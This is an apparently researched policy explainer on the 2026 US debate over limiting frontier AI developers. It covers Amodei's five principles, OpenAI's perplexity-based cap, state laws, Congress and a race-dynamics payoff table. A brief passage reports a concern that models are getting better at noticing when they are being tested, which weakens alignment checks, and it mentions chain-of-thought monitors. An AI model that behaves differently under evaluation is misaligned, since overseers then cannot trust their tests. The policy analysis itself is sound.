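# Restricting AI companies or protecting human creative power: the arguments and the evidence

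## What is the dispute about, and who is on each side?

The dispute is about whether governments should limit the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and at what point in their work. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Supporters of limits argue that these systems could harm people who never agreed to bear the risk. Opponents argue that limits slow innovation and take away part of people's creative power, meaning their capacity to invent, discover, make and build, alone or together, with or without tools.

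On 30 November 2026, the heads of two frontier AI developers asked for limits on their own industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments; testing and audits; embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's; speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement; and pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Hours later, OpenAI published a statement in which its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence, AI beyond the human level, may outstrip people. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's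 plan as obvious regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but the makers of small custom models cannot.

Amodei wrote eleven days after Anthropic, the company he heads, listed its shares, going by the date in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, and not because of any incident. Both this explanation and the claim that OpenAI's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage come from the companies themselves.

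### Where a limit can fall

A model goes through training, internal use, release and use by customers, and most of the practical disagreement is about which of these stages the law should regulate.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that data well. This is the longest and most expensive part of training, and it gives the model its basic abilities. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. Rules that apply to training include a ban on superintelligence and a duty to assess risks before a training run begins.

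A developer's own staff use a new model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one, often well before any customer sees it. Rules about commercial products do not cover this internal use, although it is where recursive self-improvement would happen. Amodei therefore wants to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. It is hard to define which uses to restrict. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asked whether a ban would already cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline.

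A developer can release a model through an app or a paid connection, which it can later withdraw, or by publishing the model's parameters. Anyone can download, run and alter a model whose parameters are published, known as an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw it. The US government has already intervened at the release stage without a new statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Officials gave the company 90 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). They lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

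The last group is the customers, such as a hospital that builds the model into its records software, a bank, or a student. Laws on medicine, lending and fraud already cover much of what they do. But when something goes wrong at this stage, a court has to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in what the customer built on it. Lorica considers this one of the harder problems of liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused.

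### Three meanings of creative power

People who say that limits would harm creativity, or innovation, or human empowerment, can mean quite different things.

Some people use "human creative power" to mean the freedom of AI engineers and founders to try out new kinds of model without asking permission. Sacks's complaint about small custom models is about this freedom. Others mean the abilities that AI gives its users, such as a biologist looking for a drug or a shopkeeper who can now write her own software. Amodei, a former biologist, says he joined the field to speed up medical research, and Altman and Brockman point to new treatments and new businesses. A third group worries that AI may displace human skill and authorship, as when an illustrator loses commissions or a company uses a novelist's books as training data. Even the White House, which favours light regulation, asked Congress in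 March 2026 to respect intellectual property.

The same rule can help one group and hurt another. A law requiring developers to get writers' permission before training on their books would benefit authors, but developers would pay more, with small ones probably paying the most relative to their size, and users might get a weaker model. A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would make little noticeable difference to ordinary chatbot users, but researchers and startups would lose the ability to study and modify such models. That loss is why open-model advocates call broad access essential to competition and scientific progress, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

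Altman and Brockman's cap on superintelligence is the oddest case, because they use human empowerment to justify both the cap and continued building. A cap might keep discovery within reach of human understanding. It would also restrict what their engineers may build, and it could deprive a patient of a treatment that a more capable system would have found. A rule that binds only the largest developers may leave a startup's freedom intact. The claim that limits reduce creativity therefore cannot be judged without specifying whose creativity and which limit.

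### The camps

Some want a ban or a halt on advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has proposed legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, wants a broader but temporary halt to all frontier development, and has started a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports the argument of Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, that Congress moves slowly and a pause would give it time to write good law.

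Amodei argues for mandatory pacing. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large and because he thinks safe development is possible. But he wants the slowdown written into law, since a single company can undo a voluntary promise by breaking it. Altman and Brockman take a similar position. They ask for shared standards and for proof of safeguards at each capability threshold (a measured level of ability at which extra duties or a stop apply), but they do not ask for a law in their statement. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios there was no way forward without regulation. Some critics of this camp share its fears. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, considers even the good practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy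 far short of what the danger requires.

Lorica, who writes the newsletter *Gradient Flow*, prefers to regulate how AI is used. He thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, and by default he would apply existing laws to AI applications, sector by sector. But he would also support security requirements for training and wants independent evaluators to have real access to the laboratories, so he and Amodei disagree less than their labels suggest.

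The Trump administration's policy is to rely on voluntary standards. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would go a step further and set up a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

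Outright opposition to any new rules has become harder to find. Sacks came close in September, when he told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump has also resisted anything that might hinder an industry he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market, yet he signed the accord two weeks after Sacks's remark. Aroneanu believes the "let it rip" camp, as he calls it, is about to break. He is campaigning for that outcome, which is a reason to treat his forecast with some caution.

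The question of who should write the rules cuts across all these positions. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, attacked Trump for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would also police competition and data protection. People on the left who want strict rules may therefore agree with Sacks about the laboratories' motives and disagree with him about everything else.

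The companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic want more scrutiny of open-weight models, and supporters of those models suspect the two companies of trying to weaken competitors. Both companies back bills that would tighten export controls on the chips Nvidia sells. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen, citing a colleague's reporting, write that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe the strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

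Both parties are also divided. Republican leaders have mostly put innovation before safeguards, but some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow development. A new AI safety caucus in the House has two Democratic chairs and one Republican chair. Democrats agree that Congress should act but disagree about how. Many voters, including Democrats, seem impatient. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

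### From the pause letter to the new Congress

The idea of a deliberate slowdown gained wide public attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored where people used them, which is similar to Lorica's argument.

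In 2025 the dispute turned to preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The House had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trump's executive order of 11 December told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" ones off from certain broadband funds.

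On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck. Amodei signed it, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Within two days it had more than 1,200 signatories.

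The signatories wanted the option to slow AI development later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The AI Daily Brief collected reactions, which were divided. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thought that a thousand employees begging for a slowdown should wake people up. Nate Soares, who wants development stopped, found the letter "a far cry from real candor". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked it as a plea to the government to "stop the very work I am doing".

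Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) answers Sinofsky's jibe by explaining that a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to the others without slowing the field. That explains why the signatories turned to the government, but not why they asked for so little. The letter is good evidence that senior people with money and careers at stake expect to need a way to slow down, but weak evidence about how soon they will need it or what most of their colleagues think.

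Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed on 12 September. It proposed embedded evaluators, joint work by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety alongside continued export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Four days later, a TechRadar column, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, noted that nobody had named a model that would arrive late as a result. OpenAI's pause that month and Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly meet that objection, though each company chose the length of its own delay.

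In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats, their largest House majority since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reported that they won the national House vote by 56% to 42%. High prices and the Iran war drove much of the result, but AI also mattered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

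Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from adding certain duties for developers. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, and Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. Before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, House Republicans hope to pass a bill from the summer that Obernolte co-wrote, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Negotiators are also trying to add the chip export bills to the annual defence act. On 4 December, AP reported no consensus on which core ideas could be included in a final law, on preemption of state laws, or on whether the Senate should create a new AI committee.

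Even with Democratic majorities in Congress, a federal limit on AI companies cannot become law before January 2029 unless Trump consents or many Republicans break with him. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. Trump also said before the election that he would "veto everything", as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

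## What limits on AI companies exist or are proposed?

The European Union and California already regulate frontier AI developers, and New York and Illinois will soon add their own requirements. These laws mostly require companies to assess and disclose their risks. The 2026 proposals go further, and several would let an authority block a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

The table shows who each limit applies to, what act triggers it, who decides and what remains unrestricted. Several laws identify the largest models by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The number 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

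| Limit and status | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who decides | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Companies offering such a model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Putting the model on the EU market; crossing the compute line | European Commission | Release without prior approval |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A new frontier model; a critical safety incident | The developer writes its own safety framework; the attorney general can sue | Training, internal use and release without prior approval |
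| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The largest developers above 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Frontier developers | Being a frontier developer | Independent auditors, whom the developer hires | The audit duty itself blocks no model |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The six companies that signed | Signing | The companies and their auditors | Everything, in law |
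| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Starting training; using or releasing the model | The developer, with yearly outside audits; the attorney general could sue | Smaller models and most adaptations of large ones |
| Amodei 1: risk assessment | Companies at or near the frontier | Starting to train a new frontier model or to use it internally | The company; evaluators or regulators see the sensitive parts | Work on smaller models |
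| Amodei 2: testing | The same | A new frontier model | Government, or testers it licenses | Models without unacceptable risk |
| Amodei 3: embedded evaluators | The same | Being a frontier company | Evaluators from government or licensed bodies | The company still runs its own research |
| Amodei 4: waiting period | The same | A significantly more capable model | The law sets 60 to 90 days; an agency can add more | Safety work; research with older models |
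| Amodei 5: capability thresholds | The same | A model reaching a threshold | A qualified agency | Models below the threshold, or above it with matching safeguards |
| OpenAI's two principles (proposed) | Developers that agree to them | Reaching a capability threshold | OpenAI names nobody | Commercial competition below the limit |
| Hassabis's industry body (proposed) | AI companies | Falling under the body's standards | The body itself | Whatever its standards allow |
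| Call to prohibit superintelligence (October 2025) | Everyone | Developing superintelligence | No named authority | All other AI |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | AI developers | Developing superintelligence; for a time, advanced AI generally | Congress | Less advanced AI |

### What the law already demands

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test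 them with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can release a model without prior approval from the Commission, which may investigate it later.

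California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has much weaker penalties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every developer above the law's computing threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

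New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will soon make frontier developers hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, and California will start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315, and calls all three transparency laws.

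A compute threshold is easy to check but quickly becomes outdated. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, cites a critic's estimate that today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ operations to train. If the estimate is right, a model trained with 1% of that compute already meets the European threshold of 10²⁵. The same critic says Anthropic used the European threshold in sample legislation that its lobbyists circulated in Congress, which would cover companies well behind the frontier.

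SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was more demanding than SB 53. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The developer would have judged that risk itself, subject to yearly audits and lawsuits by the attorney general. Under SB 53, a developer has to explain how it handles such a risk and may then release the model.

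The White House Accord has no legal force. AP reported that it covers auditors, internal controls and a board committee. A signatory that ignores it risks its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June he compared frontier models to airliners and called for independent testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. His November principles would apply controls earlier, while a model is still in the laboratory.

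The first principle, on risk assessment, would require a company to assess a new frontier model's alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend), monitoring and security each time it starts to train or internally use one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, explains that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly but could limit sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.

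The second principle is testing. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could stop a release, an internal use or a training run. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. His company experienced some of this when the Commerce Department intervened in June.

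The third principle would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Like bank examiners, they would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.

The waiting period is a response to AI's growing role in building AI. Laboratories have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. Amodei considers the extreme case, full recursive self-improvement, dangerous. To keep development short of that point, he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially, before any model with significantly greater capabilities could be used to make later models more capable. In Anthropic's own 14-day version, security and alignment work may begin as soon as the company clears the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

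The fifth principle covers pacing itself. In September Amodei suggested two methods: a cap on the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, or a block on models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers the block, because a company can get past it by making its model safer, whereas a cap only slows everyone down. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests CAISSI, the AI testing body at the federal standards institute NIST. He doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

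Under the second principle, on testing, an authority would have to show that a model poses an unacceptable risk before blocking it. Under the fifth, it could block a model that is too capable for its safeguards, even if no harm is imminent. Parekh reads the two together as close to a licence to train, and considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

Mingdong He considers whether AI should need a licence at all in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026). The paper distinguishes rules that prohibit conduct from rules that license persons. Legislators can tell which kind a bill contains from its text, without first agreeing how dangerous AI is. By this test, the EU AI Act contains both kinds, since its list of banned practices prohibits conduct and its conformity checks work as a licence. Mingdong He accepts licensing for medicines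 but concludes that frontier AI research does not qualify for it. Amodei also compares AI to medicines, as well as to cars and aircraft, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Much depends on whether AI testers can measure danger as reliably as a drug trial can, and on that point some of Amodei's critics on the safety side are closer to Mingdong He than to Amodei.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every rule. But a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers would, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and set a very high bar for blocking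 a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports his proposal that somebody write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

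The main House proposals on frontier AI so far would require less than Amodei asks for. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft from June would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a similar clause in the proposed Frontier AI Act, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also gives the industry's answer from Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA, who wants one standard for all 50 states, arguing that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would spare stricter state laws and add disclosure and audit duties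 for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

### A developer, a start-up and a novelist

If Congress enacted the five principles as they stand, a frontier developer would have to assess the risks of a much stronger model before training it and again before its staff used it. The developer would also have to report serious incidents, let official testers examine the model and allow embedded evaluators into its offices.

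If the waiting period starts when training ends, as it does in Anthropic's 14-day experiment, the developer's engineers must wait until 30 April to use the new model to improve its successor, or until 30 May if the wait lasts 90 days. Older models can keep writing code for the successor in the meantime. Safety researchers can use the new model, and the company can sell it unless the testers find an unacceptable risk. If the model has crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, the agency can stop the developer from deploying it or training it further.

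None of the five principles would apply to a start-up that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to check legal contracts, because Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier. The start-up would be free to sell the retrained model and immediately use it to improve its own software. If the agency blocked the release of the next open-weight model, the start-up couldn't adapt that one, but it would keep its copies of earlier models.

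The case would be harder if the start-up improved a strong open-weight model so much that it rivalled the best. The proposal sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether the start-up would then count as a frontier company. Existing law is clearer. Under SB 53, the test is how much compute the developer itself used. European Commission guidelines treat someone who adapts a model as its provider only if the adaptation took more than about a third of the original training compute.

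Under the principles, a novelist could still use a chatbot to test plots without asking permission or having her drafts examined. The principles would affect which chatbots are on sale, so a better one might reach her months later or never. She may already be waiting for one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

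The five principles would not help a novelist if a developer had trained its model on her novels without asking. The EU AI Act at least requires the developer to adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, though the summary need not list every book.

### OpenAI's limit and the perplexity score

Altman and Brockman would let their cap on superintelligence rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They want a common measure for setting the thresholds below that cap. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls it the closest approximation of a model's IQ.

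Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model works through the text token by token, a token being a word or part of one, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Take the natural logarithm of each, drop the minus sign and average:

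(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04

This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raising *e* to the power 1.04 gives a perplexity of 2.83, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. A model that gave all four correct tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

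OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own log-perplexity scores on 22 November. Small changes in the score have come with large changes in what the models can do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says models acquired transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to answer open mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% between 0.68 and 0.7.

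Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to exceed a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when they are being tested.

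Perplexity has several weaknesses as a safety measure, some of which Pachocki lists himself. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI computes the figures on held-out data from its internal codebase. Google and Anthropic cannot run the same test without that code, and their models divide text into tokens differently. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Written-out reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

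This last weakness could defeat the purpose of a limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi argues that perplexity covers only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and improved mostly through further training and reasoning. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of that progress. OpenAI can reply that it never proposed using perplexity alone. thezvi still considers the measure highly useful. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus thinks it is much better than compute for pacing AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Amodei has welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

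The proposed agreement has larger gaps than the number itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki also does not specify how anyone would measure or verify the milestone, according to the Reuters account in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI has published a metric and said it wants an agreement, while Amodei has named an enforcer but has not given a number.

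### An industry body or a prohibition

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A FINRA for AI could draw on industry experts, whom government agencies struggle to hire. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

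Ramzanali and Lenhart object to the comparison because FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its work. AI has no equivalent laws or agency. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's supervision. An AI industry body under a federal agency would largely avoid these objections, and would be much closer to Amodei's licensed testers.

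In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could happen safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The institute meant systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would not cover chatbots, drug-discovery tools or most of what start-ups sell. The statement does not specify who would decide when the conditions are met or how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project in its early stages.

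Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a stricter version in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would make the ban permanent and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. In practice, the pause would reach much further than the ban, because it would stop work that falls well short of superintelligence.

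### Too weak or too vague

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Amodei's own 14-day waiting period almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it can still stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that moment by 84 days, even if all progress stopped during the waits. On the same assumptions, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors must do so too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay unconditionally. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and he argues that even a six-week delay is a serious disadvantage in a race where the American companies are rarely more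 than a few months apart.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, finds the legal version too short as well. He told TechCrunch that the industry could still come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make the deeper objection that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might later do. Official approval could then give the public false confidence in a dangerous model. If they are right, longer waits and more testers would not fix the scheme, and the remaining choice would be between a general halt and accepting the risk. Amodei answers that safeguards, careful training and the ability to look inside a model can make the risks very small, though he asserts this more than he demonstrates it.

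Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would change much. He argues that companies already test their models before release, so a duty to test has little effect unless a bad result has consequences. He does not know how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 but actually follows a separate policy. Embedded evaluators have not received full employee access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The power to block a model partly answers these criticisms, because a company would then have something to lose if its model did badly in tests. That power would still depend on an agency skilled and willing enough to use it.

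Writing on 2 November, before Amodei published his principles, Lorica questioned how a ban on recursive self-improvement would be defined. He asked what it would prohibit if an AI agent ran experiments and selected the best results, and who would set the criteria for judging a model safe enough to help build the next one. But he thought short delays for safety testing were a reasonable compromise.

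The waiting period partly solves this problem. An inspector would only have to decide whether staff used the new model for capabilities research before the period ended, not whether some activity counts as recursive self-improvement, and could check much of that in computer logs. But someone must still decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities" than the last one, and a company could release a series of improvements that are each too small to count. Someone must also distinguish capabilities research from safety research, though the same experiment can serve both. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also makes the model a better product.

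Vagueness does less damage in disclosure and audit duties, such as those in Trahan's rewritten bill, than in a ban or a compulsory wait. A company that is unsure whether its coding agent is covered can report it and keep working, whereas under a ban or a wait it would have to stop work or risk breaking the law.

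## Why would companies not be careful enough on their own?

Frontier developers have reasons to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company that caused it and customers avoid models that misbehave. Supporters of limits accept this but think these reasons are too weak to make companies take as much care as the public would want.

Much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the company's decisions. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision an externality. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The owner saves the price of a filter while the neighbours pay for the laundry, so he buys fewer filters than the town as a whole would choose. Similarly, an AI company that skips a month of safety testing gains a month of sales, but if its model then helps someone attack a power grid, most of the people who lose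 power are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The company also can't lose more than it is worth, so a company worth $500 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $500 billion or twenty times that.

The benefits of AI spill over to others too. A patient may gain far more from a new drug than the AI company that helped find it will earn from her, so one could argue that companies build AI too slowly. Externalities alone therefore don't settle whether companies move too fast or too slowly.

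Competition pushes companies to move fast. The first company with a much better model can sign up the largest customers and use the model to build the next one. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Rivals could promise each other to slow down, but each would do best by breaking the promise while the others kept it.

### A race in numbers

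Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no disaster, so each can expect 50. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, but there is a 5% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The fast company can expect 0.95 × 0.80 × 100 = 76, and the careful one 0.95 × 0.20 × 100 = 19. If both are fast, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 10%, so each can expect 0.90 × 50 = 45.

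| What company A can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50 | 19 |
| A is fast | 76 | 45 |

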